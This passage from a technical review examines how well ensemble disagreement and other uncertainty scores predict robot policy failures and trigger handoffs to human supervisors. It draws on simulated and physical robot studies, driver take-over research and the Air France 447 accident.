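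| Test | Runs | Share that failed | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 200 | 80% | 38% | 89% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Household tasks, changed conditions (simulated) | 1,800 | 51% | 92% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Physical arm, new objects in view | 152 | 44% | 60% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 63% | 81% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

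Ensemble disagreement predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the alternative with the best average. That method learns what the policy's inputs normally look like and raises an alarm when they look unusual. It raised false alarms in 42% of successful runs, because a policy can often cope with an unusual scene. Different alternatives did best in different tests, and disagreement beat the best one in each test by three to nine percentage points.

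Velocity-field disagreement loses almost all of its lead when the score also rewards early warning. Its time-weighted accuracy averaged 0.60 over the three tests, compared with 0.59 for the same competing method. On the physical arm, the competing method did better, with 0.64 against 0.58. Its correct alarms came on average after 14% of the longest run, compared with 51% for disagreement. A designer whose supervisor needs time to react might accept the competing method's extra false alarms.

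Disagreement caught far fewer failures in the pushing task than in the household tasks. The pushing test had no unfamiliar conditions, so the policy failed in situations like those it had trained on. In the household tasks, the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout. This pattern would occur if the ensemble members made the same errors in familiar situations, but the two tests also used different policies, which may explain part of the gap.

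Results varied just as much between tasks on the physical arm. The trigger caught 86% of failures at placing a bowl on a plate, 64% at stacking bowls and only 30% at putting a toy brick in a drawer and closing it. The average of 60% is twice the rate for the drawer task.

### Why three alarms in four may be false

Between 44% and 80% of the runs in these tests failed. A robot in everyday use should fail less often, and its alarms will then be less trustworthy. If a share f of runs fail, and the trigger flags a share c of the failures and a share a of the successes, then

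share of alarms that are real = f c / [f c + (1 − f) a]

Römer and colleagues' averages give c = 0.63 and a = 0.19, meaning the trigger catches 63% of failures and flags 19% of successes. If 10 runs in 100 fail, it catches about 6 of them and also flags about 17 of the 90 successes, so 27% of its alarms are correct. With the same trigger, that share would be 77% if half of all runs failed and 3% if one in 100 did.

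This calculation assumes that c and a stay the same when failures become rarer. If failures become rarer because the robot works in more familiar conditions, there should be fewer false alarms, but the trigger may also catch a smaller share of failures. With the pushing task's rates of 38% and 11%, about one alarm in four is again real.

That may be good enough for a robot arm that can wait safely while someone glances at a camera image, but it is much worse when a supervisor has to stop other work each time or a car brakes hard at every alarm.

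### Telling tasks apart, and attempts at the same task

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues published a closer test of what velocity-field disagreement detects. They used ten simulated household tasks and repeated the study with three separately trained pairs of policies. Each pair began with 1,437 demonstrations covering only three of the ten tasks, then received a few more in each of several rounds. They scored 500 starting scenes, 50 per task, before the robot moved. They ran the policy three times from each scene before the first round and again after the tenth.

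Across tasks, disagreement showed no advantage over a count of demonstrations in predicting failure. The rank correlation between a task's average disagreement and its failure rate was 0.75, close to the 0.71 that Römer and colleagues had reported. Keller and colleagues also ranked the tasks by the number of demonstrations the policy had received for each, and this count reached 0.82. With only three repetitions, the difference between 0.75 and 0.82 could easily be chance.

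The initial training explains much of this. Before the extra demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had been taught and almost never on the other seven. Any score that separated taught tasks from untaught ones would have predicted failure well. Separating them is still useful, because a robot that meets a new task or building has no count to consult.

Within a task, disagreement predicted failure barely better than guessing. After ten rounds, its AUROC was 0.55 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.60), meaning that a scene that led to failure had higher disagreement than one from the same task that led to success only 55% of the time. An operator could use disagreement to decide which tasks to supervise, but it would help very little in deciding which attempts to supervise within a task.

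Part of the reason is that the outcomes were hard to predict. After ten rounds, differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37% of the variation in success, and lasting differences between scenes of the same task accounted for 20% to 25%. The rest was the 44% mentioned earlier, which no score computed before a run can predict.

### Measuring the gain from a stronger policy

A score that predicts failure is useful for a handoff only if the supervisor would do better than the original policy. Keller and colleagues tested this using a second policy as the supervisor, with the same design but trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about half for the original policy after ten rounds. Both policies ran from the same starting scenes, so they knew how much each handoff would have helped or hurt.

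Their measure works as follows:

1. Rank the scenes from the highest uncertainty to the lowest.
2. Refer the top share q to the stronger policy, leave the rest to the original one, and calculate their combined success A(q).
3. Do the same for a random ranking and for an ideal one, which refers the scenes with the largest gains first.
4. Average over every q from 0 to 1, and calculate

referral score = (average A − average A for random) / (average A for ideal − average A for random)

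A random ranking scores 0 and the ideal one scores 1. For example, at a single value of q, suppose there are four scenes, and the stronger policy would raise success by 60, 20, 0 and 0 percentage points. Referring one scene at random raises overall success by 5 points on average, while referring the best one raises it by 15. A ranking that puts the 20-point scene first also gains 5 points, so it scores 0 at this q. One that puts a scene with no gain first scores −0.5.

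The first column of the table averages the results for the policies before the first round and after the tenth, and the second column gives results for the tenth round only.

| Ranking based on | All scenes together | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Distance from training data, two versions | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.05 and 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.52 | 0 |
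| Gain observed in one earlier run | not reported | 0.27 |

Across all the scenes, the demonstration count again predicted failure at least as well as disagreement did. Within a task it always scores 0, because every scene of a task has the same count. There was little to predict, since even a ranking based on how both policies had actually done from the same scene reached only 0.27 (last row). Disagreement scored about a quarter of that.

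Keller and colleagues also calculated what share of scenes the original policy could keep if overall success had to stay within two points of the stronger policy's. The share was 21% with disagreement and 32% with the demonstration count, so neither would save a supervisor much work.

Disagreement did much better when scenes within a task differed in ways that mattered. Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the scenes, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. They trained the stronger policy to cope with such changes. The referral score for disagreement within a task rose to 0.40, and its AUROC for failure rose to 0.75. The earlier AUROC of 0.55 therefore reflects the similarity of the standard scenes as much as it reflects disagreement's ability to predict failure.

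This second test also shows that a handoff doesn't always help in an unfamiliar scene. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in half its runs and the original one in none, so handing off helped a great deal. When something partly hid the object the robot had to handle, the stronger policy did nine points worse than the original. Handing off in those scenes would have lowered success, even if the score had correctly marked them as unfamiliar.

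### One policy or several

FIPER combines two scores that need only a single trained policy, one for how unfamiliar the observation is and one for how scattered the sampled actions are. To measure scatter, it sorts the positions that the sampled action chunks lead to into small bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the positions are spread over many bins. The entropy stays low if the chunks form two tight clusters, one on each side of an obstacle, so this score, like velocity-field disagreement, can allow for several valid actions.

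Römer and colleagues reported an average balanced accuracy across five tasks of 0.78 for FIPER and 0.74 for the entropy score alone. With a constant threshold, raising an alarm when either of FIPER's two scores was too high, rather than only when both were, increased the share of failures caught from 59% to 93% but reduced the share of successful runs with no alarm from 87% to 43%.

In the 2026 tests of velocity-field disagreement, the same entropy score averaged only 0.61. Several differences could account for the drop:

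- The 2025 version added up the score over a window of recent steps. The authors chose the window length and type of threshold that gave the best time-weighted accuracy on the test tasks, which favours their method. The 2026 version used one constant threshold for every method.
- The size of the bins changed. In 2026, it was a fixed fraction of the range of the sampled positions, so if all the positions spread out twice as far, the bins doubled in size and the entropy stayed the same. Römer and colleagues found that this worked better than fixed bins on their new tasks, but it makes the score blind to the overall spread.
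- The tasks were different. In the pushing task, the score reached 0.71 when the 2025 test included blocks of unfamiliar shapes and sizes, but 0.55 in 2026, when nothing was unfamiliar.

The entropy score still reached 0.75 in 2026 on the household tasks with changed conditions, so its rank among the methods depends heavily on which recordings the researchers use.

The clearest evidence for training a second policy comes from Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues. They recorded 350 runs on each of three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. In most runs, they shifted the robot's starting position, and on two of the tasks they also shifted the object's. Velocity-field disagreement between two separately trained policies predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.775 for the best score based on one policy.

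They also applied the velocity-field formula to 16 variants of a single policy that differed only in their last layer, and got an accuracy of 0.77. Since the formula was the same, the six-point gain apparently came from training the members separately, which fits the earlier finding that members with more training in common disagree less. Most of the gain came from the nut task, where accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82. Each ensemble was a single pair of policies, though, and another pair might have done better or worse. The researchers did not train a second copy of the large policy from their other failure-detection test, so the advantage may not carry over to policies of that size.

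Their own single-policy method, coherent moment propagation, corrects a flaw in an older method, which treats the weights as if they changed randomly at each step. Suppose uncertainty about the weights gives each velocity an error with variance σ², and the policy builds a chunk in T steps of size 1/T. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the final variance is T × σ²/T² = σ²/T. With 50 steps, that is 2% of σ². But a real policy has the same weights throughout, so its errors add up and the variance stays at σ².

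The calculation in a real network is more complicated, but the effect is similar. On the robomimic tasks, the older method recovered 6% to 23% of the true spread, while the new one came within 0.2% of it. For failure detection, the better of the new method's two versions raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.77, about as good as the best of the other single-policy scores on these tasks but below the trained ensembles. On nine household tasks with the large policy, it reached 0.79, the highest of the scores tested.

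Lee and Har also avoid training a second policy, by using copies of the original with randomly altered weights. When they moved objects from their usual places, disagreement among the copies predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.96 on tasks about spatial relations, 0.89 on tasks with varied goals and 0.64 on tasks with varied objects. Drawing several actions from the unaltered policy gave 0.94, 0.85 and 0.48. Altering the weights helped each time, but the results varied much more between tasks than between the two scores. The result on varied objects may have been weak because the policy had memorised where to reach. If every altered copy still reached for the old position, the copies would agree while the robot missed the object. Lee and Har did not compare their score with a trained ensemble.

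In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) obtained a far more favourable result with simulated cars. They compared deep ensembles and dropout sampling under unfamiliar conditions and with deliberate faults. Both methods gave warnings several seconds before the car left the road. The ensembles caught most of these failures without any false alarms, even with fairly few members.

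Disagreement may predict failure better in lane keeping than in household tasks. At most points on an open road, only a narrow range of steering angles is right, so a large disagreement means that some members are wrong. A robot arm can often pick up a bowl in several ways, so members can disagree without any of them being wrong. The arm may also fail because the bowl slips, which no member could foresee. The driving result is therefore encouraging for lane keeping, but it does not contradict the one-in-four estimate for robot arms.

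### Would a handoff have helped?

In a recording, the policy stays in control to the end, so an alarm can count as correct even if it came too late. Suppose an arm has 25 seconds for a task, drops and breaks a cup after five seconds, and triggers an alarm after eight. The alarm counts as fully correct under balanced accuracy and scores 0.68 under time-weighted accuracy, even though it came three seconds after the cup broke. Conversely, if the arm almost drops the cup but recovers, an alarm at that moment counts as false, even though a supervisor might have wanted it.

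Keller and colleagues came closer to testing a handoff because they ran their stronger policy on the same scenes. But it always started with the robot and objects in their original places. They note that they did not test takeovers during a run, recovery from a mistake, help from people or the burden of intervening. A person who takes over an arm halfway through a bad grasp has a harder job than a policy that starts afresh.

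In a simulator, researchers could restore the state at the moment of the alarm and let a supervisor take over, once immediately and once after a two-second delay. Comparing those outcomes with the original recording would show how many failures the handoff prevents and how many successes it turns into failures.

When most alarms are false, the value of handing off depends on both how many flagged failures the supervisor rescues and how many flagged successes the interruption spoils. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 runs fail, and the trigger flags about 6 of them along with 17 successes. If the supervisor rescues half of the flagged failures and spoils 5% of the flagged successes, the number of failures falls from 10 to about 7.7. With the same rescue rate but 18% of the flagged successes spoiled, the handoffs don't reduce the total number of failures.

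## Trials with physical robots and human supervisors

An alarm helps only if a person responds in time, steers the robot out of trouble and then gives control back. Researchers could not test these steps with the recorded runs of robot arms or the test drives of Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger car, because the policies never handed off control.

### Measuring a handoff

Researchers can judge a handoff by asking five questions, each of which has its own measures:

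| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Was it needed? | Share of handoffs that came when the policy was failing, and share of normal runs interrupted |
| Was it early enough? | Time left before the failure became irreversible, less the person's response time |
| Did the supervisor recover the task? | Success rate with help, compared with the rate without it |
| Did control return cleanly? | Share of returns that came once the problem was solved, without another handoff straight afterwards |
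| What did it cost the person? | Number of takeovers, time spent steering and watching, other work lost, frustration |

No single measure is enough to evaluate these trials. For example, a robot that hands off at every step will succeed whenever its supervisor can do the task, but it saves the supervisor no work.

### Ten people, three simulated robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with supervisors who also had a second task. Ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robot arms that had to thread a ring over a peg, the task from the earlier training experiment. Between requests for help, they played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded and the participant switched screens to steer it. Any other robots that needed help waited in a queue.

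Each participant tried four methods in random order. ThriftyDAgger's trigger combined ensemble disagreement with its risk estimate. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for giving control back. With HG-DAgger, participants had no card game to play. They watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. The table gives averages per participant over 350 time steps.

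| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human actions | Pairs found | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 365 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 448 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and the participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less demanding and frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to follow three robots at once under HG-DAgger and felt that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in very similar situations.

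Even with the best method, participants spent 365 of about 625 seconds (58%) steering, so one person could not have supervised many more of these robots.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from ensemble disagreement, because no participant used a trigger based on disagreement alone. In the earlier training experiment on the same task, disagreement caused handoffs on 1.15% of steps and risk caused them on 0.79%, so disagreement accounted for about three in five handoffs.

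Hoque and colleagues' training runs come closer to showing the separate effects of the disagreement and risk tests, since a person at a keyboard helped the robot throughout. Adding the risk test made almost no difference on the peg task, where robot and person together completed 88% of runs with both tests and 89% with disagreement alone. It made a large difference on a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, where they completed 93% with both tests, 59% with disagreement alone and 33% with risk alone. But on the stacking task, the person supplied five times as many actions with both tests as with disagreement alone, so part of the gain may come from the person doing more of the work. Each figure comes from a single round of training.

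A robot waiting in the queue stood still, so a slow response delayed the robot but never caused a failure. Participants took about two seconds for each action. The study is good evidence of the burden that requests place on a person, but it cannot show whether a person could respond in time to a robot that has to keep moving.

### Routing a cable with a surgical robot

Hoque and colleagues also tried ThriftyDAgger on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. They trained an ensemble of five policies on 25 demonstrations and then on 1,500 further steps. During those steps, an expert took over through the robot's hand controls when the same combined trigger fired.

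The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger completed 12 of 15 runs alone and all 15 with help. The policy trained with HG-DAgger completed 10 of 15 alone and all 15 with help, but its supervisor had to watch throughout. With each method, the supervisor took over six times in the 15 assisted runs, supplying a total of 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger.

On this task, the automatic trigger did as well as a person who watched constantly. But the trial was very small. The rise from 12 successes to 15 could easily be chance, and 15 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% (at 95% confidence). A late takeover was also unlikely to do any damage, because each action moved the gripper by at most about a centimetre in each direction and the software kept it from hitting the pegs.

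### Policy steering, with an ensemble as the rival

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested EnsembleDAgger on a physical robot arm, but only as a baseline for their own method. EnsembleDAgger's trigger uses disagreement without a risk estimate. In one task, the arm had to put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", and in the other it had to insert a block into one of two holes.

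Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, has no ensemble. It works as follows:

1. Draw ten plans from a single policy, and use a learned world model to predict the outcome of each.
2. Describe the outcomes in words, and have a vision-language model judge which of them fit the user's instruction. Conformal prediction sets how probable an outcome must be to count.
3. If exactly one kind of outcome fits, carry out a plan that leads to it. If several might fit, ask the user which one they want.
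4. If none fits, ask a person to take over the arm.

The table gives the average share of each run's steps that needed a person.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | HG-DAgger | Policy steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, physical arm | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Block, physical arm | 26% | 6% | 5% |
| Nut on a peg, simulated | 27% | 20% | 6% |

On the block task, the ensemble trigger gave a human control for more than four times as many steps as a person watching thought necessary. The demonstrations covered both holes, so the ensemble members may have disagreed about which hole to use when either would have worked, as in the earlier obstacle example.

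The comparison is not quite even. A question to the user counts as only one step, although answering it may take a person several seconds. A higher threshold would also have reduced the ensemble's requests. The share of steps does not show which requests were needed.

Yuan and colleagues then retrained the robot on the same number of corrections from each method. Given vague instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", it did what the user wanted in 10 of 20 runs with EnsembleDAgger, 11 with HG-DAgger and 16 with policy steering. The underlying policy takes camera images as input, not instructions, so a robot that handled the cup perfectly but could not ask which bin to use would be right only about half the time. These results therefore reflect the value of asking more than the timing of handoffs.

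Another weakness of policy steering is that it checks its plans only two or three times per task, so it could miss a cup slipping between checks. An ensemble trigger need not have this weakness, because an ensemble can compute its disagreement for every new chunk of actions.

### Giving control back

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, measured handoffs from the policy to a human operator and back on a physical two-armed robot. Their trigger compares the current camera images and planned actions with those in the policy's training runs, without using an ensemble. It calls an operator when the match is poor at two checks in a row. Control returns to the policy when its plan again matches the training runs, under separately calibrated thresholds.

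In the main handoff test, the robot had to open the lid of a box. For each method, Tang and Zhi ran ten trials in which the box shifted by 5 centimetres, so that the robot missed the lid, and ten in which nothing went wrong. A takeover was valid if it came between the shift and three seconds after the missed grasp. A return was valid if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. For each direction,

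recall = valid / (valid + missed)

precision = valid / (valid + extra)

| Method | Takeover recall | Takeover precision | Return recall | Return precision | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | – | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |

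None of these methods uses an ensemble. RND-DAgger is the closest, because it also measures unfamiliarity. It trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the copying error as a score, which is usually high in states unlike the training data. The "wait" in the table is how long the score must stay low before control returns to the learned policy.

RND-DAgger's precision of 16% would correspond to eight valid takeovers out of 50, the total if each of the ten runs reached the limit of five handoffs. Tang and Zhi explain that RND-DAgger uses the same threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it to the policy, so a small rise in the score after the policy resumes can immediately trigger another handoff. An ensemble trigger with a single threshold could fail in the same way.

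The perfect scores of ten out of ten are compatible with missing up to 26% of such failures. AutoIntervene's thresholds came from expert runs of the same task. RND-DAgger's threshold was twice its average training score, following its published rule, and better calibration might have improved its results. The shifted box was also easy for a camera to detect. In another test, the researchers lowered an object in a way that barely changed the image. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten runs, but only after repeated failed grasps.

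The hardware made the switch to human control smoother. The operator steers with a second pair of arms, which move in step with the robot's while the policy is in control, so the operator can start correcting from the robot's current position. This avoids the sudden jump that sent Kobayashi's four-legged robot into the walls.

Tang and Zhi also compared automatic handoffs with ones the operator chose, over seven tasks such as folding a towel and packing a box. After two rounds of learning from the corrections, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs with automatic handoffs and 69% with manual ones. Excluding time spent waiting or watching, the operator steered for an average of 123 seconds per task with automatic handoffs and 180 seconds with manual ones. Tang and Zhi suggest that people tend to keep control after the problem is over, which adds demonstrations of things the robot can already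 do.

### When people step in, and how well they do

A closer look at human supervisors comes from Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*. Eight people with experience of steering robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They chose when to take over, so the study did not involve an ensemble trigger. To judge their choices, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, with a function V that estimates how close a state is to success. Progress over the last k steps is then

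V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

People tended to step in when progress had stalled or reversed. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they took over, so they seem to have reacted to a stretch of poor progress rather than to one bad move. A model built on this idea found 61% of the steps at which people intervened in held-out data, though only 18% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. Flagging steps at random, at the average intervention rate, would have scored about 8% on both measures.

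This affects thresholds that designers derive from people's behaviour, as in HG-DAgger. If people wait for the robot to get stuck before taking over, the disagreement recorded at that moment comes from late in the failure. A trigger with that threshold might fire no earlier than the people acted.

The human corrections were often poor. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and about 30% of the periods of human control left the robot further from success. After an action taken during an intervention, the estimated number of steps remaining averaged 3.16 times the number after the best action in the same state, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations.

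These figures probably understate people's skill somewhat. The reference policy may prefer one way of grasping an object, so a person who used another good one would score badly. The controls also allowed only movement in three directions and opening or closing the gripper. And a clumsy correction can still keep a run from failing. Even so, the supervisors in most of the simulated experiments never make such mistakes, so those experiments are likely to overstate how much a handoff helps.

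These participants were already watching the robot, whereas someone whom an alarm interrupts must first find out what is happening.

### How long drivers take to respond

Research on automated cars gives the best measurements of how long people take to take over control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. Average times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a one-minute countdown.

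Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the warning used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, take-over alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter take-over times.

People also take longer to respond when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond when they had three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. But a fast response may still be a poor one. Two other reviews they cite concluded that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and that ten seconds seemed adequate.

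At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds and 139 metres in ten. A disagreement trigger would have to fire that far ahead of the danger to help a distracted driver. Hoel's simulated truck had about eight seconds' warning of the stopped vehicle, but only because the simulator supplied exact positions at long range.

Almost all of these studies took place in driving simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Martens and Zhang (2020) also warn, in a later presentation titled *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. They add that averages hide the much slower drivers, among whom collisions occur. In the study with the one-minute countdown, the standard deviation of takeover times was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took about 29 seconds.

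Practice also helps, as drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment responded faster the next time. A trigger that rarely fires interrupts people less but also gives them less practice at taking over.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), traces the accident to a handoff from the autopilot to the pilots. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand.

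The aircraft compared several measurements of the same quantity, so this was sensor redundancy rather than a learned ensemble. But the principle was similar, because the automation handed control to people when sources that should have agreed were inconsistent.

The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The two copilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised that the wings had lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the airspeed readings failed.

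The trigger worked, since the automation stopped relying on bad airspeed data. Flight Safety Foundation describes the flight control system as reacting as designed. The failure came during the recovery. Neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. The system had also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, so the pilots took over an aircraft that was easier to mishandle than usual.

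The accident shows that a person can be present, qualified and alerted at once and still fail to recover, but a single accident cannot show how often such handoffs fail.

Another cause BEA lists is that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. An ensemble's disagreement score could give a supervisor even less information, because it does not identify a faulty part or a missing piece of knowledge. People may then supply their own explanations. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars. One believed that the system could not keep going on empty roads because it had too little input, and another avoided using it in busy tourist areas. Such theories affected when drivers relied on the car, although the drivers could not check them.
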